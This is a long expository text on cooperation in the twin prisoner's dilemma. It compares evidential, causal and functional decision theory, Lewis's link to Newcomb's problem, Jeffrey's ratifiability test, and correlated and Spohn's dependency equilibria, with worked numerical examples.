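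The objection succeeds against the argument in its numbered form. The argument infers that the players are alike from the fact that both are rational, so it shows only that they act alike when they act rationally. When Rose supposes that she acts irrationally, she supposes that she is no longer like Bill. Her defender can't reply that cooperating may be the rational choice, because that is what the argument was meant to prove. The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* claims that if both players are rational, they have identical ways of deciding. But two people can both reason well in different ways. Two students can get a sum right by different methods, and when the sum changes, only one of them may make a mistake.

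Binmore's objection doesn't apply to players who are alike for other reasons. Lewis (1979) remarks in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that two partners may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. If Bill shares Rose's blind spots as well as her insights, then anyone who supposes that she makes a mistake has reason to suppose that he makes it too.

Binmore also argues that if two players are bound to act alike, they are playing a one-player game, not a prisoner's dilemma. He grants that the reasoning would be correct for identical twins if the question were which genetically determined behaviour best spreads their genes. Howard distinguishes that case from the puzzle. For the genes that two relatives share, the sum of the payoffs matters: 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating then gives a higher total whatever the other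 does, so the dilemma disappears. In the puzzle, Rose and Bill have separate interests, however alike they are, and Rose would be delighted to end up with both caps. Howard also imagines players who differ in everything except how they handle a prisoner's dilemma, and who could hardly count as one individual.

### How alike the players must be

In the running game, an evidential decision theorist will cooperate if p(C₂ | C₁) exceeds p(C₂ | D₁) by more than ½, even if she isn't certain that the players will choose alike. Suppose Bill has the same probability *m* of matching Rose whichever choice she makes. Then p(C₂ | C₁) is *m* and p(C₂ | D₁) is 1 − *m*. The difference is 2*m* − 1, which exceeds ½ when *m* exceeds ¾.

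If *m* is 0.8, Rose expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting. If *m* is 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from cooperating and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 from defecting. So a twin who matches her seven times in ten is not similar enough for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

For other payoffs, the condition is

*m* > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

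The more the players gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the less alike they need to be. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, Collins (2022) works through a version with prison sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 10 years, where the threshold is about 71 per cent.

Bill may also be more likely to match Rose's choice when she makes one choice than when she makes the other. Suppose he cooperates 95 per cent of the time if she cooperates and half the time if she defects. Her choice then predicts his well if she cooperates, but no better than a coin toss if she defects. The two probabilities that he cooperates differ by 0.45, and she expects 1.9 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

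### Newcomb's problem in two cells

The dispute about twins closely resembles one about a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. Players who take only the opaque box can expect to find a million in it. But whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets a player a thousand dollars more.

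Steven Brams showed in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975) that making the payoffs of Newcomb's problem symmetric turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis went further and argued that the two are the same problem. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and a prisoner who declines it causes the *other* to receive a million. The caps work the same way. Rose can keep her own cap, worth 1, and she receives Bill's, worth 2, if he hands it over.

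Each prisoner, then, has an offer of a thousand. Each may also get a million, but can do nothing to affect whether it comes. The two problems seem to differ only in what the million depends on: in one, the other prisoner's declining a thousand, and in the other, a prediction. Lewis removes this difference in steps:

- The prediction need not come before the choice. What matters is that the choice can't affect it.
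- Nobody need actually make a prediction. It is enough if the million depends on some process whose outcome *could* support one.
- One such process is simulation: make a replica of the player, put it in a replica of her predicament, and see what it does.
- The replica may be imperfect. Lewis would allow a working scale model, or beads on an abacus.
- The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

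Lewis measures a replica's reliability by averaging the probability that it matches the player given that she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches her given that she declines. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, declining has the higher conditional expected utility when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. For a thousand and a million dollars, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the running game *r* is ½, which gives the threshold of ¾ again. Newcomb's predictor therefore doesn't need to be extremely accurate, and Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life".

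### Reasons for keeping the two problems apart

Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that a player can be nearly certain that both will choose alike without facing a Newcomb problem. Suppose Rose is 98 per cent sure that she will cooperate, and has separate grounds for being 98 per cent sure that Bill will cooperate whatever she does. The probability that they choose alike is about 96 per cent. But her choice carries no information about his, so she expects 1.96 from cooperating and 2.96 from defecting, and both decision theories favour defecting. (Spohn would not let her assign a probability to her own act, but the example shows why overall agreement is the wrong thing to measure.)

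Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts such cases but denies that they refute Lewis, who had in mind players who *reason* alike, not players who happen to decide alike. Lewis's own measure supports this reading. Bill matches Rose with probability 0.98 if she cooperates and 0.02 if she defects, so his average reliability is 0.5, no better than chance. Lewis was willing to call even such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, though one in which the two decision theories do not conflict. If that conflict is essential to Newcomb's problem, only some prisoner's dilemmas qualify. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, makes the converse point that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoner's dilemmas, since the predictor must also have the right preferences.

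José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the two problems conflict. To face a Newcomb problem, he held, Rose must be highly confident that Bill will match her. But then she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and if she thinks only two of the four outcomes can occur, she doesn't believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. When *m* is 0.8, for example, the two decision theories already disagree, while the outcomes in which the players differ still have a probability of one in five. Bermúdez's objection applies only as *m* approaches 1, and even then a causal decision theorist will answer that Rose *could* defect while Bill cooperates, however sure she is that this won't happen.

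Bermúdez also argued that Newcomb's predictor isn't a player in a game, because it all but knows what the chooser will do, doesn't really make a choice, and has no preferences about the outcomes. Badici answers that the predictor may be wrong, could have predicted otherwise, and presumably prefers true predictions to false ones. The last point is a little strained, because a wish to be right is unlike Bill's stake in the caps. But Lewis's claim concerns the decision each prisoner faces, and Bill's wishes matter to Rose's decision only as evidence about his choice.

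Susan Hurley separated the problems for another reason in 1991. She noticed that people find cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma more attractive than other choices that evidential reasoning supports equally well. She argued that two prisoners can together bring about an outcome both prefer, and that people are responding to this collective power rather than to a correlation. Newcomb's chooser has no such partner, though people may mistakenly treat the predictor as one. Hurley may well be right about why cooperation appeals to people. That would not undermine Lewis's comparison, which concerns the evidential and causal arguments, but it does mean that someone can consistently cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

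### The causal verdict

Gibbard and Harper recommend taking both boxes. Lewis agreed, and held that a prisoner should defect no matter how alike the two partners are or how certain they are that they will decide alike. Rose gains 1 by defecting, because her choice has no effect on whether Bill hands over his cap.

Lewis could therefore accept that the players will choose alike and that the game will end with 2 each or 1 each. He rejected the last step of the symmetry argument, the inference from this to the claim that Rose should choose as if she were selecting one of those two outcomes.

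One objection to Lewis's reasoning is that pairs of twins who follow it get 1 each, while pairs who reason evidentially get 2 each. Gibbard and Harper answered a similar objection about Newcomb's problem by saying that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will do well. A similar answer applies to twins. Given what their partners did, a cooperating twin took 2 when 3 was available, while a defecting twin took 1 when the alternative was 0. The cooperators did better because they had cooperative partners, which neither of them caused. Evidential decision theorists find this unsatisfying, since a player who cooperates can *expect* to have a cooperative partner, and they see no reason to ignore that when choosing.

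Leslie (1991) tries to give Rose something nearly as good as causal influence. He imagines a universe whose other half contains a double who does whatever he does. If Leslie throws a stone, so does his double, and a bird in the other half dies as surely as if Leslie had hit it himself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as true causation for getting things done. He thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points about replicas.

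Lewis's theory of counterfactuals suggests a reply. For Leslie to have thrown a stone that he did not in fact throw, only a small change to events in his half of the universe is needed. For his double to have thrown one as well, a second change is needed. The closest world is therefore one in which only Leslie throws. Leslie can insist that the person who throws would no longer have a double, but a causal decision theorist will agree that if Leslie had acted differently, the two would not have matched.

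### Would the correlation survive self-knowledge?

Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in a way that gives up its case for cooperating. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he argued that a rational agent who knows her own motives will usually find that her choice is no evidence of what caused it.

The standard example is a gene that causes cancer and also gives people an urge to smoke. Here smoking itself is harmless, but smokers are more likely to have the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking. The advice changes if the agent can feel the urge, or "tickle". Once she has noticed it, she already has evidence that she has the gene, and choosing to smoke gives her no more. According to Eells, a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, they screen off her choice from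 the cause.

In the earlier example of a strong common cause, p(C₂ | C₁) exceeded p(C₂ | D₁) by 0.64 as long as Rose didn't know whether the cause was present. If she can tell from her own feelings, the difference is zero, and she should defect. Even if her feelings are a correct guide only nine times in ten, and have no other bearing on what either player does, the difference is 0.39, which is still too small for cooperation. If they are correct eight times in ten, the difference is 0.53, just large enough for cooperation.

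Eells thus rejects the premise that Rose's choice is evidence about Bill's, at least for agents with enough self-knowledge. Lewis replied in 1981 that people who lack such self-knowledge still have to make decisions, and that a theory of rational choice should not give them bad advice.

Twins pose another difficulty, because Rose may know what she wants and believes, and know that Bill wants and believes the corresponding things, without knowing what they will decide. If the twins weigh arguments alike, her motives alone don't screen off her choice from his. Eells later extended the defence to cover deliberation itself. As Rose notices herself leaning towards cooperation, she learns that Bill is probably leaning the same way. By the time she acts, she has already taken this evidence into account, so defecting looks better. But if that thought moves her towards defecting, it has probably moved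 Bill too, and she may still learn something from her final choice about whether he stopped where she did.

### Jeffrey's test of ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory of conditional expected utility, also wanted to keep it without having to recommend cooperation. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that agents should make only *ratifiable* decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, assuming it is the agent's final decision, carrying it out has at least as high a conditional expected utility as any alternative. The test separates deciding from acting, since a person can decide one thing and do another by accident or through a last-minute change.

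Suppose Bill's choice matches Rose's *decision* with probability 0.9, and that a slip between her decision and her act tells her nothing more about him. Her conditional expected utilities are:

| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to cooperate | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Having decided to defect | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Once Rose has decided to cooperate, she expects more from defecting, so only the decision to defect is ratifiable. Jeffrey could therefore reach the causal verdict without using causal probabilities. He accepted that Rose's decision is evidence about Bill's, but denied that choosing an option with a higher conditional expected utility is rational if she would regret the decision before acting on it.

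His result depends on the prisoners' acts being correlated only through their decisions. Bas van Fraassen pointed out, as Jeffrey acknowledged, that the acts might be correlated even given the decisions, so that if one prisoner fails to act as decided, the other probably fails too. Suppose Bill matches what Rose does with probability 0.9, whatever she had decided. She then expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting under either decision. Cooperating is now ratifiable and defecting is not, although nothing has changed causally.

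Collins objects to the symmetry argument on similar grounds. He argues that a prisoner who has settled on silence should realise that she would do better by confessing, so her decision is unstable. He also argues that the expected utility calculation rests on a false assumption, because the prisoners' choices are separate events. This second objection is weaker, because the calculation requires only a correlation, and separate events can be correlated, as two actors' illnesses can be. An evidential decision theorist can reply to the first objection that if Rose is inclined to switch at the last minute, her twin probably is too.

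### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Lewis that correlation alone is no reason to cooperate, but they think Rose should still cooperate with her twin. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), they treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which more than one person or machine may compute. Two calculators of the same design will display the same answer to the same sum. Neither influences the other, but if the answer to the sum had been different, both would have displayed that different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*.

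If Rose and Bill compute the same function, she should compare what would happen if its output were "cooperate" with what would happen if it were "defect". Both players would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, so she should cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the twins' choices are causally independent but deny that they are *counterfactually* independent.

The theory can also cover a twin who may not be a perfect copy. Suppose Bill computes the same function as Rose with probability *q*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *c* whatever the function outputs. Rose then expects 2*q* + 2(1 − *q*)*c* if the output is "cooperate" and 1 + 2(1 − *q*)*c* if it is "defect", so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds ½. This resembles the evidential threshold, but *q* is the probability that the players share a procedure, whereas the evidential threshold concerns any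 probabilistic dependence. If a shared gene or upbringing makes two people cooperate through different procedures, their choices may be strongly correlated while *q* is zero. An evidential decision theorist who can't screen off the common cause may then cooperate, but a functional decision theorist will defect, just as she will smoke in the story about the gene.

The theory requires her to reason about impossibilities. If the function outputs "defect", it is mathematically impossible for it to output "cooperate" on the same input. The usual accounts of counterfactuals offer little guidance about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no complete theory of such counterfactuals.

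In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection, that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then flips its sign. If it means the opposite abroad, the two calculators compute the same function. Which function the foreign calculator computes therefore depends on how people interpret its display as well as on what happens inside it.

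This hardly matters for exact duplicates, since any sensible interpretation will treat them alike, but it matters more for the imperfect twins that Lewis thought were common. Rose and Bill compute different functions if the description is fine enough to include Rose's hesitations and the order in which she considered the arguments. Under a coarser description they compute the same function, but perhaps so do many strangers. Rose can put a probability on *q* only if there is a fact for her to be right or wrong about, and her decision depends on whether that probability is above ½.

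## Equilibria in which players believe their choices are correlated

If Rose believes that Bill will probably do whatever she does, she may have a reason to cooperate, at least on evidential reasoning. But Bill is choosing at the same time, using his own beliefs about Rose. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices and beliefs that no player has reason to depart from. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Robert Aumann and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn each proposed a kind of equilibrium without this requirement, but only Spohn's allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

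### Advice from a mediator

Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium* in 1974. Suppose a mediator picks a combination of choices at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only which choice to make. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can expect to gain by ignoring the advice while the other follows it.

In some games a mediator helps. Suppose two people must each choose to insist or give way. If both give way, they get 6 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that person gets 7 and the other gets 2. Without a mediator, the only Nash equilibrium that treats them alike has each giving way two times in three, and each then expects about 4.67. Now suppose that half the time a mediator tells both to give way, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide which of them to tell to insist and which to give way.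 Someone told to insist knows that the other will give way, so obeying brings 7 and disobeying 6. Someone told to give way thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other will too, and expects about 4.67 from either choice. So neither gains by disobeying, and each expects 5.25 overall.

In the running game, the mediator can't sustain cooperation. Suppose the mediator advises Rose to cooperate, and let *q* be the probability that Bill got the same advice, given that she did. If she obeys, she expects 2*q*. If she defects, she expects 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. She gains 1 by disobeying, whatever *q* is. So no correlated equilibrium includes advice to cooperate, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

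The mediator correlates the players' choices, but once Rose has heard the mediator's advice, she learns nothing more about Bill from her own choice. Her position is the same as in Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, except that the advice replaces her own decision.

Peter Vanderschraaf and Herbert Gintis nevertheless used correlated equilibria to explain social norms, on the grounds that people follow a norm if others do. This works well for a norm such as driving on the same side of the road, since nobody wants to be the exception, but it can't explain a norm of cooperating in prisoner's dilemmas, where everyone would like to be the exception.

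### Spohn's alternative

Spohn thought of his own kind of equilibrium in 1982 but dismissed it as causal nonsense. He then firmly believed in taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He later changed his mind about both the equilibrium and Newcomb's problem, and published the idea in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003). He was bothered by the standard conclusion that fully rational players will defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. He thought this conclusion refuted the theory of rationality behind it, and came to think that the theory's mistake was in how it treated a single round.

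A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over the players' choices in which every act with positive probability maximizes conditional expected utility for the player who takes it. Write u(i, k) for Rose's payoff when she does i and Bill does k. In a dependency equilibrium, for every act i that she takes with positive probability and every alternative j,

Σₖ p(k | i) × u(i, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | **j**) × u(j, k).

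The corresponding condition for a correlated equilibrium is

Σₖ p(k | i) × u(i, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | **i**) × u(j, k).

Bill must satisfy the same condition with his own payoffs. The formulas differ only in the letter in bold. When Rose considers switching from i to j in a correlated equilibrium, she keeps the probabilities of Bill's choices given i, so she asks what she would gain by breaking the dependence between her choice and his. In a dependency equilibrium she uses the probabilities given j, so she looks for the best act while keeping the dependence.

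The joint distribution also includes a probability that Rose will cooperate. Spohn interprets this as other people's belief about her, which fits his earlier rule that agents may not assign probabilities to their own acts.

### The equilibria of the running game

The prisoner's dilemma was Spohn's main example, with the running game's payoffs. Let *x* be the probability that Rose cooperates, *y* the probability that Bill does, and *c* the probability that both do. Then

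V(C₁) = 2*c* / *x*

V(D₁) = 1 + 2(*y* − *c*) / (1 − *x*)

If Rose takes each act with positive probability, each must be at least as good as the other, so the two values must be equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

*c* − *xy* = *x*(1 − *x*)/2.

The left-hand side is how much more likely joint cooperation is than it would be if the choices were independent. Bill's payoffs give the same equation with *y*(1 − *y*)/2 on the right. Both equations can hold only if *x*(1 − *x*) = *y*(1 − *y*), which means either *y* = *x* or *y* = 1 − *x*.

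If *y* = *x*, the players are equally likely to cooperate, and the probabilities of the four outcomes are:

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
| Rose defects | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

The probability that Bill cooperates is (1 + *x*)/2 if Rose does and *x*/2 if she doesn't. Both of her acts therefore have a conditional expected utility of 1 + *x*. When *x* is 0, both players defect and get 1. When *x* is 1, both cooperate and get 2. For values in between, each sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. For example, when *x* is ½, both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each exploits the other with probability 1/8. Rose expects 1.5 from either act. If a mediator drew the players' acts from the same distribution and advised Rose to cooperate, she would expect 1.5 from obeying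 and 2.5 from defecting.

In the intermediate equilibria, the two probabilities that Bill cooperates differ by exactly ½, the threshold at which cooperating and defecting have the same conditional expected utility. These equilibria are fragile because players who maximize conditional expected utility will keep choosing both acts only if the correlation happens to be at this threshold. The strong common cause in the earlier example produced a difference of 0.64. That pattern is not a dependency equilibrium, because players who defect could expect more by cooperating.

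The other solution, *y* = 1 − *x*, gives an asymmetric family of equilibria in which *x* lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3*x*(1 − *x*)/2. Bill exploits Rose with probability *x*(3*x* − 1)/2, and she exploits him with probability (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*x*)/2. Rose's expected payoff is 3(1 − *x*) and Bill's is 3*x*. When *x* is 1/3, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and Rose's exploiting Bill each have probability 1/3. Rose then expects 2 and Bill expects 1, which he could have guaranteed by defecting.

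### Acts that nobody takes

Counting mutual cooperation as an equilibrium raises a technical problem. If Rose never defects, the probability that Bill cooperates given that she defects is undefined (zero divided by zero), so defecting has no conditional expected utility to compare with that of cooperating.

Spohn solves this by treating such a distribution as the limit of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for some sequence of these distributions, every act to which it gives positive probability has a conditional expected utility in the limit at least as high as any alternative's. Let ε be small, and suppose that both players defect with probability ε, each defects while the other cooperates with probability ε², and otherwise both cooperate. As ε shrinks, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, and the probability that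 Bill cooperates given that Rose defects, ε/(1 + ε), approaches zero. In the limit, cooperating therefore has a conditional expected utility of 2 and defecting 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Another sequence would give a different result. If each player defects by accident with probability ε, independently of the other, then Bill almost certainly cooperates when Rose defects, and the value of defecting approaches 3 as ε goes to 0. But the definition requires only that *some* sequence works. Spohn counts mutual cooperation with probability 1 as an equilibrium because the lapses *could* be correlated, even though they could also be independent.

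When both players are certain to cooperate, their choices show no correlation. The equilibrium depends on Rose's belief about what Bill will do if she defects, and on Bill's corresponding belief about her. Neither ever defects, so they could play this way with many partners and never find out whether those beliefs are true. In the intermediate equilibria, a long enough record of play would show whether cooperators meet cooperators more often.

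Spohn would rather treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can exist even when the condition has probability zero. He used limits in his definition because game theorists are more familiar with them. Under that definition, all Nash equilibria of two-player games are dependency equilibria, but *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition under which some Nash equilibria are not.

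### A common cause instead of a loop

Spohn originally dismissed the idea because it seemed to require a causal loop. If Bill chose after seeing what Rose had done, his choice could depend on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium her choice also depends on his, and two acts can't each cause the other.

Spohn's solution relies on what happens when a causal model leaves out a variable. If a model of the weather left out air pressure, a falling barometer might seem to cause the storm. Spohn proves more generally that what looks like a causal link in a small model may reflect a common cause in a larger one.

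Decision theorists usually use the whole model to represent the agent's beliefs and desires, so her state of mind doesn't appear as a variable within it, even though it causes her act. Spohn suggests that Rose's state of mind and Bill's may be linked, and that leaving them out makes it look as though the two players' acts influence each other. The two criminals in the original story have had plenty of chances to shape each other's expectations during a long career together, and they need not lose those expectations when the police separate them. They can influence each other back and forth over such a period without creating a causal loop.

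A common cause explains how Rose's belief about Bill could be true, which answers the charge that the players must be thinking magically. But Lewis already accepted that two prisoners might be alike because of their shared history, and still thought that they should defect. So Spohn needs a further argument to show that Rose should act on her belief.

Spohn also makes an argument about when a rational agent decides, which he illustrates with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will receive money ($10,000 in Spohn's version) if at midnight she intends to drink an unpleasant toxin at noon the next day. Spohn thinks she should drink it, even though by noon the money no longer depends on what she does. If she had meant to reconsider at noon, she would not really have decided at midnight and would not have got the money. In his view, rationality requires her to maximize the conditional expected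 utility of her decision rather than that of the act considered at the last moment.

Spohn tests this reasoning in a dialogue between himself and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that Rose is free to break the link between her choice and Bill's, and would be better off defecting while he cooperates. Spohn calls this the hardest question. In the toxin puzzle, a person who isn't committed to drinking loses money, whereas a player who breaks the commitment in the prisoner's dilemma apparently harms only the other player. He suggests that there may be joint commitments that it would be irrational for either player to violate, but doesn't explain why. He then retreats to the weaker claim that players *may* be linked and that cooperation is a rational possibility when they are. At the end the sceptic asks whether Spohn believes every word of it, and Spohn answers that he doesn't know how he could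 tell.

Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus later joined Spohn to develop the theory in a longer manuscript, *Dependency Equilibria*, marked as submitted to *Theoretical Economics*. The three consider an objection close to Eells's, that Rose already knows her own state of mind, and answer that the joint distribution describes a social pattern as an outside observer would see it. Rose is aware of her own state of mind, but she doesn't learn about it as she would learn about the weather from a report.

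This answer is hard to accept, because Rose has to choose using everything she knows, however she learned it. The theory is more plausible if she knows her motives but can't tell in advance what they will lead her to do, as may happen with twins. Even then, it requires evidential decision theory. The manuscript claims to be neutral between evidential and causal decision theory because it explains the correlation causally, but a causal decision theorist can accept the whole explanation and still defect.

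### Too many equilibria

In his earlier article, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn accepts the conclusion of the symmetry argument but calls the argument too quick, partly because it doesn't rule out mutual defection. His own concept doesn't rule it out either, since mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium.

To reach cooperation, the theory therefore needs a way of choosing between equilibria. The obvious rule is to choose the one that is best for both players, and Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus observe that this rule makes cooperation rationally required. But as the sceptic in the dialogue points out, a dependency equilibrium consists partly of Rose's beliefs about Bill, and she can't adopt a belief just because holding it would benefit her. Spohn replies that the players derive their beliefs from their belief in each other's rationality rather than choosing them. However,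 that derivation leads to cooperation only if rational players already favour cooperating, which is what the theory was supposed to establish.

Other games have much stranger equilibria. Suppose two friends can meet at a good café, where they get 2 each, or a poor one, where they get 1 each. If they miss each other, they get nothing. Suppose each believes that whichever café they choose, their friend will go to the other one. Both choices are then worth 0 to each of them, so neither has a reason to change. This is also a dependency equilibrium, even though they are certain to miss each other.

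No player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium can be lower than their maximin payoff, because at least one act guarantees that much. Any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. This is because the better outcome can be almost certain while any player who departs from it expects what that act would have brought in the worse equilibrium. Mutual defection supports mutual cooperation in this way, because each player cooperates and expects that if they were to defect, the other would too.

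The second result means that maximizing conditional expected utility never rules out an outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium, but it also makes the theory poor at prediction. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Proposers in experiments often offer a roughly equal split, which a dependency equilibrium can explain if the proposer expects an unfair offer to be rejected. But when many divisions are possible, every one of them is a dependency equilibrium.

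Portakal and Sturmfels measured how large these sets are in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022). They studied the equations that hold when every act has positive probability, and named the set of solutions the *Spohn variety*. In a game with two players and two acts each, there are four unknown probabilities, one for each pair of acts. They must add up to 1, and each player's two acts must be equally good. These three equations usually leave a curve of solutions. With three acts each, there are nine probabilities and five equations, which leaves a four-dimensional set. The Nash equilibria of a typical game, by contrast, are isolated points.

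According to *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which describes software for calculating these equations, the Spohn variety of a two-by-two game with typical payoffs is an *elliptic curve*, a kind of curve defined by a cubic equation. The running game is an exception because its symmetry splits the curve into two simpler ones, the symmetric and lopsided families.

In games with more than two players, the set of equilibria can be narrowed by specifying which players' choices may be linked. *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024) represents the permitted links by a network, and gives an example in which the resulting equilibria are better for the players than a Nash equilibrium. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) presents these equilibria as intermediate between Nash and dependency equilibria. Rose and Bill are either linked or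 not, so their two-player game has no intermediate case.

### What the players would have to know

Epistemic game theorists justify Nash equilibria by showing that players who know certain things about one another must be in one. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus do the same for dependency equilibria. Suppose Rose and Bill assign the same joint probability distribution to their acts, each knows that the other does, and each knows that the other maximizes conditional expected utility. Then neither can give positive probability to an act that doesn't maximize the other's conditional expected utility. Their shared distribution is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

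The proof is as simple as the one for Nash equilibria, and the three authors describe it as trivial. It shows which correlated beliefs players can keep holding once both know about them, but not why Rose and Bill would have correlated beliefs or why they would have the same ones. A public announcement could give them a shared distribution, but Rose would still need a reason to believe what it implied about Bill.

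The manuscript also adapts a 1990 model by Brian Skyrms to describe how players might reach an equilibrium by thinking. A player begins with rough probabilities for everyone's acts, including her own. She works out which acts look best, shifts some probability towards them, and repeats the process. In Skyrms's model, the players' choices are independent, and any point where the process settles is a Nash equilibrium. With correlated choices and conditional expected utility, any such point is a dependency equilibrium. Rose now assigns probabilities to her own acts, which Spohn's earlier principle forbade. She and Bill may reach different equilibria unless they start with similar beliefs.

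If the players' probabilities shift separately, any correlation between their choices may gradually disappear. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus therefore propose a procedure that shifts probability towards *combinations* of choices in which everyone does what looks best. Suppose Rose and Bill both start with a probability of 0.45 for mutual cooperation, 0.45 for mutual defection, and 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. Cooperating is worth 1.8 to each of them and defecting 1.2, so they shift probability towards mutual cooperation. This makes cooperating look even better and leaves the value of defecting unchanged, so they end up certain that both will cooperate.

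A weaker correlation gives a more surprising result. Let the starting probabilities be 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Defecting is worth 1.6 and cooperating 1.4, so the players move towards mutual defection. As they do, a defector becomes less likely to meet a cooperator, so the value of defecting falls while the value of cooperating stays at 1.4. The two values are equal once the other three outcomes have each lost a fifth of their probability. The players stop there, each 40 per cent likely to cooperate. If they overshoot slightly, cooperating looks better and they move all the way to mutual cooperation.

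So players whose correlation was too weak to justify cooperating can reach a stronger one by reasoning alone, even though neither their similarity nor their history has changed. This suggests that the procedure partly creates the correlation it is meant to preserve. Experience would be a better foundation. The manuscript mentions players who record how often each combination of choices has occurred, instead of only what the other player did. Such a record would show whether one player's cooperation had tended to accompany the other's.

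### Kantian players, evidential players and magical thinkers

Economists have described similar behaviour without assuming that it is rational in Spohn's sense. In 1975 Jean-Jacques Laffont imagined people who assume that everybody will behave as they do. John Roemer developed this into a theory of *Kantian equilibrium*, which he set out in a 2019 book. In a symmetric game, each player chooses the act they would like everyone to choose. In the running example, that act is cooperation, as it was for Hofstadter's superrational players.

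Roemer sees this as a quasi-moral rule that people follow because they want to do the right thing, provided that others do it too. They needn't believe that Rose's choice is evidence about Bill's. The rule is hard to apply when players are in different positions, though Roemer suggests some ways to extend it. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus regard his equilibria as a special case of theirs. This is correct if each player picks an act, because a player who believes that the other will match any departure can't expect to gain by departing. But it is incorrect if players may randomize with separate dice. In the version of the game where exploiting a cooperator yields 5, the best shared rule was to cooperate three-quarters of the time. If the players follow that rule with separate dice, their acts are independent, and defecting has the higher conditional expected utility.

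Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami came closer to Spohn's concept in 2015. They give each player a *social projection function*, which specifies how likely the other players are to act in each possible way, given what the player does. In a *consistent evidential equilibrium*, each player chooses what is best according to their own function, and the function correctly predicts what the others do given that choice. The functions can take any form, so the theory isn't limited to symmetric games. If they are constant, a player's choice carries no information about what the others do, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus say that for two players the concept is essentially the same as a dependency equilibrium.

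The two concepts differ when there are more than two players. Suppose Ann joins Rose and Bill. Rose's function links Bill's choice and Ann's choice to her own, but treats them as independent of each other given her choice. Bill's function treats Rose's and Ann's choices the same way. Usually no single joint distribution fits both functions, so the players can't all know one another's beliefs and share them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami can accept this more easily than Spohn because they regard projection as a mental shortcut for dealing with uncertainty about other people, not as part of ideal rationality.

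The forum post *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* sketches another generalization of Nash equilibrium, for players who don't follow causal decision theory. It is meant to model cooperation between players who believe they are similar, rather than between players who predict each other.

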